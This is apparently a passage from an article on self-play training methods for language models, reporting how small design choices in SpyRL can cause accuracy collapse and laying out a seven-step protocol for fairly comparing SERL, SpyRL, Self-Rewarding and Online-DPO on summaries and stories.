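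Some training runs collapse instead of leveling off. When Wang and colleagues trained SpyRL's writers and voters at the same time instead of in turn, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 68.2% to 53.1%, whereas the usual version reached 79.5%. Accuracy also fell, to 61.9%, when they stopped adjusting rewards for the spy's harder role. Neither experiment tested writing, but both show that one detail can determine whether a self-play method improves or damages a model. A team that reruns a rival's method and gets such a detail wrong could report a collapse that the method's developers never saw.

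Wang and colleagues also cite *Towards Understanding Self-Play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) as evidence that long self-play can degrade a model. A result at one point in training is therefore weak evidence of how the model will perform later. A curve of scores over the whole run is much more informative, especially if it continues past the peak.

### A fair comparison

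The teams that developed these methods could easily run a study that could rank them. It might compare SERL, SpyRL, Self-Rewarding and Online-DPO on summaries and stories as follows.

1. **Start every method from one named checkpoint.** The researchers first give the model the supervised training that Self-Rewarding needs, including practice at grading, and then start all four methods from the result. Self-Rewarding is then complete, and no rival has less data. Repeating the study from a base model would show whether the ranking depends on the starting point.

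2. **Use the same prompts and the same budget.** Each method trains on the same 3,000 articles and 3,000 story prompts and may generate the same total number of tokens, including verdicts and votes. Each also gets the same number of trial runs for choosing its settings, and if possible its original developers check the set-up.

3. **Train each method three times and save checkpoints throughout.** The runs continue to twice the planned budget, so that plateaus and collapses are visible. The researchers choose one checkpoint per run using separate prompts and a judge that takes no part in the final test.

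4. **Compare every pair of models directly.** Four methods and the starting model make ten pairs. With 780 test prompts per task, enough to detect a true win rate of 55% in most cases if there are no ties, and both orders for each pair, one judge gives 15,600 verdicts per task. Each of a method's three runs answers a third of the prompts, so the repeated training adds nothing to the cost of judging. The starting model also competes against a second set of its own outputs, to check for an offset.

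5. **Use two judges from families unrelated to the trained models.** Both judges see outputs written to the same length limit. Human raters compare a random sample of the same pairs, with at least two raters on each, so that the researchers can correct the judges' win rates and measure how far people agree.

6. **Test extra computation separately.** In the main test, every model writes one answer. In a second test, every model may generate four times as much text and use it for refinement, for choosing among several samples, or for anything else that doesn't involve an outside judge.

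7. **Publish wins, ties and losses for every pair.** Bradley–Terry strengths can summarize the table, but the researchers also report each pair where the direct result differs from the model's prediction by more than chance would explain. If SpyRL beats SERL directly and SERL has the higher strength score, the honest result is that the order depends on the opponent.
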